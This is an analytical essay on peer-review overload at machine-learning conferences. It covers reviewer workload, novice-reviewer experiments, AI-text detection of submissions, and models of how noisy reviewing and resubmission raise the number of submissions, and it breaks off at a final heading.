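Cortes and Lawrence compared reviews that arrived before the 2014 deadline with those that arrived after it. Late reviewers were slightly less confident (by about 0.1 on a five-point scale), wrote about 4% less and gave higher scores. All three differences were statistically significant. The correlation between the two committees' scores fell while the late reviews were coming in and recovered during the discussion, but the sample was too small to show that the late reviews caused the dip. Lateness is also a poor measure of workload, because the late group included people the chairs had only just recruited. If hurried reviewers tend to be generous, overload might lead a conference to accept more flawed papers as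 well as reject more good ones.

*Optimizing Peer Grading* (2025), a review of research on students who grade one another's work, reports that many studies link more than five reviews per student to disengagement or rushed grading, and that individual studies recommend at most four or five. ICML reviewers had five or six papers each in 2026. The threshold of five may not apply to them, however, because student assignments are usually much shorter than conference papers and student graders have less at stake.

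A change at the ALMA telescope is a rough test of whether lighter loads improve reviewing. Its expert panellists used to read around 100 proposals each, and now applicants rank sets of ten. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the applicants' rankings vary about as much as the panellists' independent scores did before discussion, so a tenfold cut in load didn't make individual judgments visibly more consistent. But the reviewers changed at the same time, from chosen experts to anyone who applied, and closer attention may have made up for less expertise. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names. Some applicants review poorly, and *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* suggests that requiring applicants to review may contribute to this.

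### What the novice reviewers at ICML 2020 showed

An experiment at ICML 2020 found that novices can write better reviews than established reviewers under favourable conditions, although many critics assume that quality falls when overloaded conferences recruit less experienced people. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) invited master's students and junior PhD students, mostly from five leading American universities, to write one trial review each. The organisers picked the best 52 of the 134 students who handed in a review. Only 12% of those chosen would have met ICML's usual criteria for self-nominated reviewers. Each then reviewed three real submissions, with a senior researcher available to answer questions.

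The chairs invited about two-thirds of the main pool based on the reviewers' experience, past reviewing or a recommendation. The rest nominated themselves, which required at least two papers at leading conferences and some reviewing experience. Area chairs rated the reviews without knowing which group had written them.

| | Selected novices | Invited reviewers | Self-nominated reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
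| Number of reviewers | 52 | 2,060 | 952 |
| Area chairs' rating of reviews (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Average length in characters | 4,759 | 2,953 | 2,647 |
| Took part in the discussion of a paper | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| Updated the review after the authors replied | 61% | 47% | 34% |
| Own rating of their expertise (1–4) | 2.83 | 3.01 | 2.92 |

The novices did better on everything in the table except expertise. They also had only 3.0 papers each, compared with 5.4 in the main pool, which fits with a lighter load producing better reviews. But their other advantages could also explain the difference. The organisers had selected the novices for writing good reviews, mentored them, reminded them more often and assigned them papers by hand that matched their interests better. Novices may also have tried harder because they knew they were in an experiment. And length may have impressed the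 area chairs, since the novices' reviews were about two-thirds longer than average.

Comparing the self-nominated reviewers with the invited ones gives a better idea of what happens when a conference simply lowers its requirements. The self-nominated reviewers were generally more junior and had no special selection or mentoring. They wrote shorter reviews, took less part in discussions and gave slightly higher scores, contrary to the common belief that junior reviewers are harsher. Their own ratings were just 0.09 points lower, and an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 that Stelmakh and colleagues cite also found that reviews by drafted authors were only marginally worse than those by invited reviewers.

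More surprisingly, that analysis also found that people reviewing for a major conference for the first time wrote better reviews than those who had done it before. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that people may put more effort into their first reviews and become less engaged later. That would be consistent with reviewer fatigue, but the analysis compared different people in the same year, so it can't establish that individual reviewers got worse over time.

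Replacing experts with novices therefore doesn't have to make the comments worse, at least as area chairs rate them. The effect on decisions is less clear, because a student can write a careful, helpful review without knowing that somebody proved the same result ten years ago. The organisers regarded novices as an addition to experienced reviewers, not a replacement.

The ICML result also applies only to a small, carefully chosen group. Stelmakh and colleagues thought their method could produce several hundred reviewers a year, whereas ICLR's reviewer pool grew by more than 3,300 between 2025 and 2026. Most new reviewers at today's conferences join because they or their co-authors have submitted a paper. They do no trial review, have no mentor, and often have twice as many papers to review as the ICML novices had.

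## What a weak submission costs

A conference gives every paper that passes its first checks the same number of reviews, however poor the paper is. Arbuzov and colleagues allow two hours for a proper review and three reviews per paper, so each submission takes six hours of expert time. At that rate, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took about 184,000 hours, or 92 working years, and three-quarters of that time went to papers that the conference rejected.

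Not all rejected papers are weak. When Arbuzov and colleagues later simulated ICLR 2027 from its public scores, about one in five of the rejected papers belonged in the top third by the quality that reviewers agree on. Weak submissions therefore account for less than three-quarters of the hours, but the exact share is unknown. The hours spent on rejected papers also have some value, because authors learn from the reviews.

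### How long a review takes

The two-hour figure is an assumption, and the same researchers used three hours in their later paper. That raises the cost of a submission from six hours to nine. It also raises the estimate for the 125,048 reviews that ICLR 2027 had collected by early November from 250,000 hours to 375,000. (Those reviews covered 40,458 papers. Adding 1,682 desk rejections and 492 early withdrawals gives about 42,600 submissions, far fewer than the 60,000 reported around the deadline. The higher figure may have included abstracts that authors registered without submitting a paper.)

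No published study appears to have timed reviewers at a machine-learning conference, so the best evidence is what reviewers report in other fields. ISMIR, a conference on music and computing, surveyed 46 of its experienced reviewers around 2021, and they reported an average of three hours per review, with answers from 30 minutes to eight hours. Among journals, *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations* found a median of three hours, and *Scientific sinkhole* found about four hours for a first review and two for a revised paper. *A billion-dollar donation* uses six hours, citing surveys that gave between 5 and 8.5. It cautions that all such figures are self-reported and that people tend to overestimate how long they work.

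Individual accounts from computer science report longer review times. In *NeurIPS 2024 Area Chair Experience*, a reviewer reports needing about six hours to review a well-written paper in a familiar area. Wu (2026) says in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* that a review for the main computer-architecture conferences takes about a day, and that each committee member has around 15 papers. People who write about their reviewing are probably more conscientious than most reviewers.

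Three hours per review is probably a more accurate estimate than two. The 92,000 reviews for NeurIPS 2026 would have taken about 276,000 hours at three hours each and more than 550,000 at six. These totals exclude discussion with authors and the work of area chairs.

### A worked example

Suppose a conference has 20,000 papers, three reviews per paper and 16,000 reviewers. It then receives 5,000 more papers, all weak, from authors who don't review. Finally, a tenth of the reviewers leave. The table uses the same two-hour assumption as before.

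| | Reviews needed | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer | Hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60,000 | 16,000 | 3.75 | 120,000 |
| With 5,000 weak papers | 75,000 | 16,000 | 4.7 | 150,000 |
| After a tenth of reviewers leave | 75,000 | 14,400 | 5.2 | 150,000 |

The weak papers take up 30,000 hours of reviewers' time and add almost one review to each person's load, the same increase as if a fifth of the original reviewers had left. The hypothetical departures in the last row add only half a review per person.

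If each weak paper brought an author who wrote three reviews, the other reviewers' load would stay at 3.75 reviews each, but the field would still spend the extra 30,000 hours. If authors send half of the weak papers to another conference after each rejection, the field eventually spends 60,000 hours on the 5,000 papers.

If each paper received four reviews and each review took two hours, reviewers spent about 23,000 hours on the quarter of ICLR 2025 submissions that authors withdrew.

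### Polished papers with little in them

The example gives every paper the same reviewing time, but some weak papers take much longer to reject than others. A reviewer can reject a badly written paper by pointing to faults that anyone can see. *Concluding Thoughts on Reviewing for NIPS 2016* (2016), a reviewer's blog post, describes one submission that was easy to reject because nearly every reviewer criticised its writing. The blogger still spent well over two hours listing its flaws and later regretted it. A professor had suggested two hours per review as a benchmark, or a little more if the paper looked publishable.

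Reviewers can't take that shortcut with a polished paper. They have to check whether the comparisons are fair, whether the proof holds and whether the idea is already published. Then they have to explain the problem well enough to convince an area chair. *Discovery Stack Pilot*, a trial at a journal, gives a rough idea of how long such checks take. Reviewers who judged both quality and impact reported 3.5 hours per review, compared with 1.7 for those who judged only impact.

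AI tools can remove a weak paper's obvious faults without improving the research. Suppose it takes one hour to reject a paper with obvious faults and three hours to reject one without them. If 60% of weak papers have obvious faults, the average is 1.8 hours. If AI polishing cuts that share to 20%, the average rises to 2.6 hours, an increase of 44%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured rejection times for the two kinds of paper.

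*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment on abstracts, offers indirect support. People made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, and felt more confident about their edits when the text read smoothly. But people with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more, so smooth writing may be less likely to mislead experts.

Wu reports the opposite impression from computer architecture, where authors feel that low-quality papers used to be hard to understand even with effort, while weak papers written with AI obviously lack depth. If so, AI has made some bad papers quicker to reject. This impression isn't backed by data either, and it may apply only to the careless papers that people notice.

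*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) suggests recording how long people take to check proofs or reproduce results. It would combine those times with other counts in a measure of pressure on reviewers:

pressure = claims submitted × cost of checking each claim ÷ time available for checking

Under this formula, a 25% rise in the time needed to check each paper does as much damage as a 25% rise in submissions, but counts of papers and reviewers would show only the rise in submissions.

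### Desk rejection moves the work to chairs

Desk-rejecting a weak paper saves its reviewers' time, but someone has to identify it first. Shan and colleagues object that with screening, the chairs would have to sort through thousands of flagged papers.

Even a simple check of references took a lot of work at ICLR 2026. The organisers found that many submissions cited publications that did not exist or gave badly wrong details for real ones, errors that language models are known to make. ICLR used software to extract each paper's references and look them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. This raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and the program chairs then checked them all again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. The organisers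 attribute part of the year's high desk-rejection rate to these cases, but do not report how many there were.

An invented reference is good evidence that the authors did not check their bibliography. It makes the rest of the paper less trustworthy but doesn't prove the results are wrong.

In 2025, NeurIPS chairs did similar work for the conference's track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. To protect reviewers' time, they screened every paper by hand, sometimes with three people on one paper, and checked every desk rejection a second time.

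Screening would still be worthwhile in the worked example. If it takes 15 minutes to judge whether a paper deserves review, screening all 25,000 papers takes 6,250 hours and saves up to 30,000. Four program chairs, the number ICML had in 2026, would each need about 1,560 hours, which is most of a working year. If 1,700 area chairs shared the work, each would need less than four hours. But area chairs are already busy. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) describes the workload of an area chair who received 16 papers, substantially more than in any earlier year, and found it hard to fit the work into weekends and spare hours.

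### AI-generated submissions and their detection

The most thorough check of AI-written submissions so far comes from the 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS. Its rules allowed authors to use AI in their research, but the writing had to be substantially human, with AI doing only copy-editing or similar work. The track chairs used Pangram's detector to check compliance (NeurIPS, 2026). The detector divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window to which it assigns a more than 75% chance of containing AI text. A paper's score is its share of flagged windows.

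| Venue | Papers tested | Score of 50% or more | Score of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT 2022 (accepted papers) | 159 | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 (accepted papers) | 204 | 1.0% | 0% |

FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, publishes papers that resemble position papers. Its 2022 papers predate ChatGPT, so the zero in that row suggests that the detector rarely mistakes human writing of this kind for AI. The other rows show that AI writing spread quickly in one year and that position papers are an extreme case. ICLR 2026 received its submissions several months earlier, and only 9% of them had more than 50% AI text, according to Plagiarism Today.

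A paper could score 100% without being written entirely by AI, because a few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a window. The chairs therefore repeated the test with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Smaller windows also miss more AI-written text. When the chairs tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, all ten scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones.

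They also had a language model alter passages from ten of the 2022 papers in various ways. The detector flagged the passages that AI had written or substantially rewritten, but none that it had only proofread or lightly copy-edited. Ten passages are too few to show that the detector's error rate is low.

The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. For another 123, they asked the authors for proof, such as a version history showing that the ideas existed before the AI edits. In some decisions, the chairs also considered whether the authors had declared their use of AI or had submitted several papers as sole author.

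Using authors' histories to decide whose papers deserve attention could hurt newcomers. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what happens when writing becomes cheaper while the total time for checking stays fixed. Readers know each author's reputation, ρ, which is the probability that the author's papers are correct. A correct result is worth V to them, a wrong one does damage D, and checking a paper costs c. They check a paper when

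c ÷ V ≤ ρ < 1 − c ÷ D

Readers ignore authors with low reputations, trust those with high reputations without checking, and check those in between. With V = 1 and D = 2, a checking cost of 0.2 means that readers check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9. As papers multiply and readers have less time, the cost rises, and at 0.5 they check only authors between 0.5 and 0.75. Conference reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, so the model doesn't describe ordinary reviewing well. It fits screening better, because chairs can look up the authors.

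### What detection can show about quality

Detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, which is a poor guide to a paper's quality. The position-paper chairs were enforcing a rule about how papers were written. They argued that AI-written text is often slick, can drift from what the authors meant and leaves reviewers to verify it, but they did not measure whether the papers they rejected were worse than the others.

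Even an accurate detector makes mistakes at this scale. The chairs cite audits that found Pangram's false-positive rate to be below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a conference with ICML's 24,661 submissions could wrongly flag about 25 human-written papers. Shan and colleagues add that screening for AI text can disadvantage authors who use AI to polish their English, and that people who submit fake papers will learn to pass a predictable test.

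ICML's chairs are also worried about "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers that are small variations on one theme. If a group divides one good paper into five thin ones, the conference needs 15 reviews instead of three, which takes reviewers 24 more hours. Detectors don't help here either, because a person could have written all five, and each might look reasonable to a reviewer who hasn't seen the others. ICML says generative AI has made the problem worse but gives no count. If it finds such abuse, it may reject every paper by any author of an offending submission, including papers by a group leader who knew nothing about it.

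AI can also make papers sounder. Before the 2026 deadline, ICML gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 drafts. Wu reports on surveys after this programme and a similar one at STOC, a theory conference. About 92% of participants found the feedback helpful, and 35% of those with theory papers found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Without the feedback, reviewers would have had to find those gaps, and might have missed them. These figures are authors' own assessments, and using AI to check a paper is different from having AI write it.

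On *AiraXiv* (2026), a platform that accepts papers by both humans and AI, AI-generated submissions scored lower on average than human-written ones, both among papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected. But AI reviewers gave those scores, and the experts did accept some AI-generated papers. Neither source measures how often the claims in AI-assisted papers are correct. It would be unreasonable to treat all AI-assisted papers as weak, especially when nearly half of the papers in a NeurIPS track score 50% or more on an AI detector.

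### Whether weak papers drive experts away

Shan and colleagues argue that a flood of low-quality AI papers would add to reviewers' work and make reviewing feel futile, because reviewers would spend their time documenting flaws in papers that nobody meant to be valid. The most experienced reviewers would then withdraw, leaving less qualified people to advise everyone else. The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this argument.

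| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Weak papers add to the number of reviews | Measured |
| Reviewers spend much of their time on them | Plausible |
| The wasted effort makes reviewing feel futile | Plausible |
| The most experienced reviewers withdraw | Conjectured |
| Feedback to other authors gets worse as a result | Conjectured |

At ICLR, about a third of first-round ratings were clearly low in each year from 2023 to 2025. The number of reviewed papers grew 2.4 times over that period, so the number of low ratings more than doubled. "Clear accept" ratings fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total, while ratings just below the acceptance threshold rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. The growth seems to have brought in many middling papers, though reviewers may also have become less willing to give high scores. Arbuzov and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

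If low-rated papers took as long to review as others, they would take up about a third of reviewers' hours. But nobody has recorded review time by paper quality, and reviewers may spend less time on papers they dislike.

**Futility.** People probably resent wasted effort, and a few respondents to the software-engineering survey complained that weak papers demotivated them. However, Shan and colleagues present no data on reviewers' feelings, and even a demotivated reviewer may continue out of duty or to keep the right to submit.

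In the survey reported in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, 12 of the 14 researchers who had written more than 36 conference reviews in a year had tenure. Senior people in that field were still doing much of the reviewing, which is some reason to doubt that they are withdrawing, although the survey excluded anyone who had stopped reviewing.

A conference could use its own records to test whether weak papers drive reviewers away. Reviewers who bid on similar papers can receive batches of very different quality, partly by chance. The organisers could compare reviewers whose papers mostly got low scores from the other reviewers with those whose papers scored better, and check how many in each group returned the next year. If fewer of the first group returned, that would suggest that weak papers put people off, beyond the effect of the number of papers assigned.

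If experienced reviewers left, feedback could get worse. The experiment with novice reviewers at ICML 2020 suggests that the effect would depend on who replaced them and how much support the newcomers got.

Authors can also lose feedback even if no reviewers leave. Papers at ICLR 2027 received about a fifth fewer reviews each than papers the year before. In its guide for area chairs, the conference sought only three completed reviews per paper, so at least part of the drop was deliberate.

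## How unreliable reviewing attracts more submissions

When reviewers make more mistakes, a mediocre paper has a better chance of acceptance, so its author has more reason to submit it. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model this effect mathematically in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. They argue that heavy reviewing loads make reviews less accurate, that inaccurate reviews attract more submissions, and that the two effects reinforce each other. Their model describes journals, and they did not estimate it from conference data, so it is unclear how well it applies to machine-learning conferences.

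### Why authors hold papers back

Bergstrom and Gross start from a model of grant competitions that the economists Adda and Ottaviani published in 2024. They apply it to a community with one elite journal and one very large journal that publishes everything else. Each author has one finished paper and decides whether to submit it to the elite journal.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the paper, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
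| X | The author's private signal of quality: θ plus an error with standard deviation σX |
| Y | The review score: θ plus an error with standard deviation σY, the review noise |
| v | The extra reward for publishing in the elite journal |
| c | The cost of submitting there, including the delay in publishing elsewhere |
| k | The journal's capacity, as a share of all papers |

Nobody observes a paper's true quality, θ. The journal accepts every paper whose review score, Y, is above a bar. Authors judge their chances from their own signal of quality, X. Those who think their papers are weak screen themselves out, because they would probably bear the burden of submitting, c, only to be rejected.

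Two conditions determine the outcome. The marginal author, who is just indifferent between submitting and not, must expect to break even:

chance of acceptance × v = c, so the chance of acceptance = c ÷ v

The accepted papers must also exactly fill the journal's capacity k, so the acceptance chances of all submitters must add up to k. Adda and Ottaviani proved that only one combination of acceptance bar and marginal author meets both conditions, and that this combination is stable.

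### A worked case

Suppose the journal has room for a fifth of all papers (k = 0.2), the reward is five times the cost (v/c = 5), and both errors have a standard deviation of 1. The marginal author then has a one-in-five chance of acceptance.

An author with private signal x should expect a quality of only x/2, because half of the variation in private signals is error. The review score will also average x/2, with a variance of 1.5 (0.5 from the author's remaining uncertainty about quality and 1 from review noise), or a standard deviation of 1.22. The marginal author has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, so the bar is 0.84 standard deviations, or 1.03 points, above that author's average score. The bar that exactly fills the journal is then 0.95. About 55% of authors submit, and the journal accepts 37% of what it receives.

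If σY doubles to 2, the outcome changes as follows.

| Author's private ranking of the paper | Chance of acceptance, σY = 1 | Chance of acceptance, σY = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 90% of papers | 49% | 39% |
| Better than 75% | 35% | 31% |
| Better than 50% | 22% | 24% |
| Better than 40% | 18% (stays out) | 21% (submits) |
| **Share of authors who submit** | **55%** | **66%** |

Noise in reviewing hurts authors with strong papers and helps those with middling ones. If only the original 55% submitted and the marginal author's chance of acceptance stayed at one in five, everyone with a stronger paper would have a lower chance than before, and the journal would accept too few papers to fill its pages. It therefore has to accept more, which raises the marginal author's chance above one in five and makes submitting worthwhile for authors who used to stay out. Reviewers then have a fifth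 more papers to read. Authors also lose as a group, because submission costs use up 66% of the total reward for publishing instead of 55%.

A larger reward also attracts more submissions. With the noise at 1 and v/c doubled to 10, about 74% of authors submit.

### How load and noise reinforce each other

So far the noise in reviews has been treated as fixed. Bergstrom and Gross add that it rises with the reviewing load. Editors prefer their most accurate reviewers, so when submissions rise they must either give those people more work or invite less accurate ones. Both make reviews noisier, which attracts more submissions and adds to the load again.

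In one of their calculations, the noise depends on the share of papers under review, L, as

σY = 0.25 + √L

When 55% of authors submit, this gives a noise of 0.99, almost the same as in the worked case. If v/c then doubles to 10, the share who submit rises to 74% with the noise held constant and to about 76.5% with the loop included, so the loop adds only about 2.5 percentage points.

Its strength depends on two slopes. Around the worked case, a ten-point rise in the share of authors who submit raises σY by about 0.07, and that extra noise brings in a little under one more point. Each extra submission therefore leads to about 0.09 further submissions in the next round. Call this number g. The total increase is then

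first increase ÷ (1 − g)

If g is below 1, each round adds less to the load than the one before, and the load settles at a higher level. If g is 1 or more, the load keeps growing until every author submits. In the worked case, that would happen only if a ten-point rise in submissions raised σY by about 0.8, nearly doubling it.

In a footnote to the preprint of their paper, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) accept that the runaway case could happen in principle but think it unlikely under reasonable assumptions. Kuhle describes the same work as showing that noise can push peer review into collapse and refers to its "tipping point", which is a stronger claim than Bergstrom and Gross make. They mainly predict that the system will settle at a heavier load with worse decisions.

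The formula for σY is only an illustration, though, and is not based on data. If reviewers' accuracy fell sharply once they had more than, say, six papers, the loop could be much stronger near that point.

### Why a surge fades slowly

Because the basic equilibrium is stable, a one-time surge in submissions should eventually fade. Without the loop, it would fade as soon as its cause had passed, because authors would go back to their old behaviour. With the loop, the surge makes reviews noisier, and the noise keeps some extra authors submitting. Their papers keep reviews somewhat noisier than before, so the system takes several rounds to recover. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this as one reason why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic have lasted, but they argue it informally and do not model the timing.

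Each extra paper leads, on average, to g more in the next round, so the surge fades more slowly when g is larger. If 10,000 extra papers arrive once and g is 0.09, the loop brings 900 extra papers in the next round and about 80 in the one after. If g is 0.8, it brings 8,000 and then 6,400. A weak loop therefore can't sustain a surge for long, though resubmission of rejected papers can.

### Several venues and resubmission

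Authors in the basic model get one attempt. Bergstrom and Gross then divide the same capacity among several equally good journals and let rejected authors try the next one. Fewer authors submit at all, because resubmitted strong papers force each journal to raise its bar. But those who do submit try several times, and the total load rises in the paper's example. Unreliable reviewing makes this worse because authors learn little about their paper from a rejection, so they have less reason to give up.

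In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can always submit to another journal. Only the best 20% of papers are submitted, and all of them are eventually published. The marginal author has a one-in-five chance of acceptance each time, and so needs five attempts on average. The rejections only deter submission of the other 80%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, studied resubmission in computer science specifically. Their model has one prestigious conference, which can stand for several equivalent ones, and a "sure bet", such as posting the paper on arXiv. The sure bet is worth 1 to the author and the conference is worth V. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any later outcome by η, a number below 1 that measures patience. For a paper with a chance P of acceptance in each round, submitting until it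 gets in is worth

V × P ÷ (1 − η(1 − P))

Resubmitting a paper until it is accepted is worth more than the sure bet when P, the chance of acceptance on each attempt, is above (1 − η) ÷ (V − η). With V = 5 and η = 0.7, values that Zhang and colleagues often use, the cut-off is 7%. An author who knows the paper's quality will keep submitting it even with a 7% chance each time, which takes about 14 attempts on average. Faster decisions raise η and make authors more persistent. At η = 0.9, the cut-off falls to 2.4%.

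The conference accepts weaker papers than its bar suggests, because a paper below the bar can be resubmitted until it draws three generous reviewers. Zhang and colleagues call this difference the resubmission gap. To keep out papers below a certain quality, the conference has to set its bar well above that quality, so it repeatedly rejects good papers that it later accepts. Lowering the bar doesn't necessarily help, because weaker papers then become worth submitting.

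In the simplest version of the model, half of all papers are good and half are bad, authors know which is which, and each paper gets three reviews. To discourage authors from submitting bad papers, reviewing must be accurate enough that the conference accepts no more than 7% of them.

| | Each reviewer is right 70% of the time | Each reviewer is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three reviewers favour a bad paper | 2.7% | 6.4% |
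| Papers with two favourable reviews that the conference can also accept | 23% | 2% |
| Chance that a good paper is accepted in one round | 44% | 22% |
| Reviews a good paper needs in total | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| Reviews per paper, counting bad papers that nobody submits | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Here a modest fall in accuracy nearly doubles the load, because each good paper needs nearly twice as many attempts, though nobody submits bad papers in either case. In the Bergstrom–Gross model with one journal, by contrast, noise increases the load because more authors submit.

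In the more realistic versions of the model, where authors are unsure how good their own papers are, better reviews and better self-assessment still reduce the reviewing load. Requesting more than three reviews per paper rarely helped. Zhang and colleagues estimated the distributions of quality and review scores from ICLR's 2020 and 2021 reviews, but they chose the values of V and η themselves. They mention a "vicious cycle" in which heavier loads lead to worse reviews and more resubmissions, but they treat reviewers' accuracy as fixed, so their model leaves out the effect of load on review quality.

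### What happens to rejected machine-learning papers

Nobody has measured how many papers move between NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR after rejection. One obstacle is that ICML and NeurIPS release rejected papers only if the authors agree. Each available study traces part of this movement.

Cortes and Lawrence looked for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680 of them. The most common destinations were AAAI, with 72 papers, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, with 57. ICML had accepted 33, later NeurIPS conferences 15 and ICLR 13, so only about 5% of the rejected papers are known to have reached one of these three main conferences. These figures leave out resubmissions that were rejected again, which would also have used up reviewers' time.

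*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) has the same limitation. Of 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected, 71.2% never appeared on arXiv or in an indexed venue, and only 280 got into a later ICLR. Some of the missing papers were probably abandoned, while others may have been rejected by several more conferences.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) provides a better estimate of repeated attempts. The researchers searched for later versions of 1,857 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers whose reviewers had raised an ethical concern. They checked each possible match by hand and confirmed 446 resubmissions, or 24%. The true share is probably higher because many rejected papers are not public, though papers with ethical problems may not be typical. In 217 of the 446, the authors had made no visible changes in response to the concern, so the next reviewers faced the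 same problem.

These studies give a rough range for the share of submissions that are resubmissions. In the earlier resubmission formula, that share is r × (1 − a) once submission numbers are steady. At ICLR's acceptance rate, it is 18% if authors resubmit 24% of rejected papers and 58% if they resubmit 80%. The share is lower while the number of new papers is growing quickly. Even so, NeurIPS 2026 would have rejected about 23,000 papers at its usual acceptance rate, and ICLR 2027 received about 42,600 submissions a few weeks or months later.

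Resubmission also prolongs a surge, even if review noise stays the same. If 10,000 extra papers arrive once and 80% of the rejected ones return each time, about 5,800 come back in the next round, then 3,400, then 2,000. If 24% return, the surge falls to about 300 papers after two rounds. Stricter reviewing can postpone work instead of saving it. In the research community simulated in *Science Utopia?*, stricter acceptance increased reviewing work by 14% although the number of new papers barely changed.

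Some conferences have tried to discourage unchanged resubmissions. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes several that asked authors to declare earlier rejections, and AISTATS 2017 automatically showed senior committee members the reviews from some earlier conferences. Zhang and colleagues found that passing old reviews on to the next conference reduces the reviewing load but hardly improves the set of accepted papers. It may also disadvantage resubmitted papers, since reviewers tend to judge a paper more harshly when they know another conference has rejected it.

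Resubmitted papers are not necessarily weak. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that papers online for more than three months before the ICLR deadline had higher scores and acceptance rates than newer ones in each year from 2017 to 2020. It presented this as evidence that resubmitted papers do well, but a paper can be online early for other reasons, such as a well-organised group finishing it early. Still, the finding fits Zhang and colleagues' prediction that much of the reviewing load comes from borderline papers, which are good enough to be worth resubmitting.

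### How well the loop fits machine learning

The biggest mismatch between Bergstrom and Gross's analysis and machine-learning conferences is in capacity. Bergstrom and Gross assume that the journal publishes a fixed number of papers, so every extra submission makes acceptance harder for everyone, which gives authors a reason to submit less. Machine-learning conferences have mostly let the number of accepted papers grow with submissions.

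With a fixed acceptance rate instead of a fixed capacity, the model's two conditions give a different result. In the same worked case, where 55% of authors submit and the journal accepts 37%, doubling the noise now raises the share who submit to about 90%, compared with 66% under fixed capacity. With the same formula for σY, g rises from 0.09 to about 0.4. The loop still settles, but it adds about two-thirds to any initial increase. A surge of 10,000 papers would bring about 4,000 extra papers in the next round and 1,600 in the one after. A steady acceptance rate is therefore an important reason to expect a stronger loop at conferences than at journals.

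Reciprocal reviewing counteracts this effect. In the model, the pool of reviewers stays the same size as submissions increase. At a conference, most new papers bring an author who has to review, so the pool grows too. Reviews become noisier only to the extent that the new reviewers are less accurate or the conference gives each paper fewer reviews.

The evidence that heavier reviewing loads make reviews noisier is mixed. The NeurIPS consistency experiments showed no clear increase in noise between 2014 and 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues measured noise at ICLR as the variation among reviews of the same paper divided by the variation between papers. This ratio rose every year, from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. In their simulations, the chance that ICLR would reject a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

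At least until 2025, the noise rose because more papers were close to the borderline, not because reviewers became more careless. Between 2023 and 2025, the variation between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variation among reviews of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The self-screening model instead predicts that submitted papers would differ more in quality, because weaker authors who used to stay out would begin to submit. Something else must have been happening too, such as the influx of middling papers or the reluctance to give high scores mentioned earlier.

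The drop in reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 is the clearest link between reviewer load and unreliable decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points in one year. They attribute 2.5 to 3.1 points of this to fewer reviews and 1.6 to 2.2 points to a coarser rating scale. They see both changes as attempts to cope with the load, though ICLR may have had other reasons to change the scale.

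The ICLR figures also allow a rough estimate of how many submissions the noise could have attracted. Dividing Arbuzov and colleagues' measure by the number of reviews per paper and taking the square root gives σY in the model's units. It rose from about 0.83 in 2023 to 1.17 in 2027. In the worked case, this increase raises submissions by about 9% if the number of places is fixed and by a little over 40% if the acceptance rate is fixed, whereas the number of reviewed papers grew more than eightfold. This suggests that noise explains only a small part of the growth, although the calculation leaves out resubmission and competition between conferences, which would increase the effect.

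The single-journal model also can't explain the sudden jump in 2027. Reviewed papers rose by 115% in one year, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 14,000 of them were beyond the earlier trend. In the model, submissions can rise by at most 83% from the worked case, because at that point every author has submitted.

No study has directly tested whether machine-learning authors submit more when they think reviewing is unreliable, but there is some evidence that they respond to the downsides of submitting. In the survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences such as ICLR that publish rejected papers with their reviews. More than half of these authors mentioned that later reviewers might hold the rejection against the paper. The answers suggest that public rejection deters some weaker submissions, as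 a higher c would in the model, but they don't show that authors also respond to noise in reviewing. A conference could test this by asking authors to estimate their chances of acceptance before submitting and comparing those estimates with the consistency of its decisions over several years.

The reward v is fixed in the model, but employers value an acceptance because it is evidence of good work. If decisions become visibly random, employers may care less about them, and fewer people would then find it worthwhile to submit a paper that will probably be rejected. This could weaken the loop, but it would probably take years, since hiring committees have few better signals.

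### When a paper costs almost nothing to write

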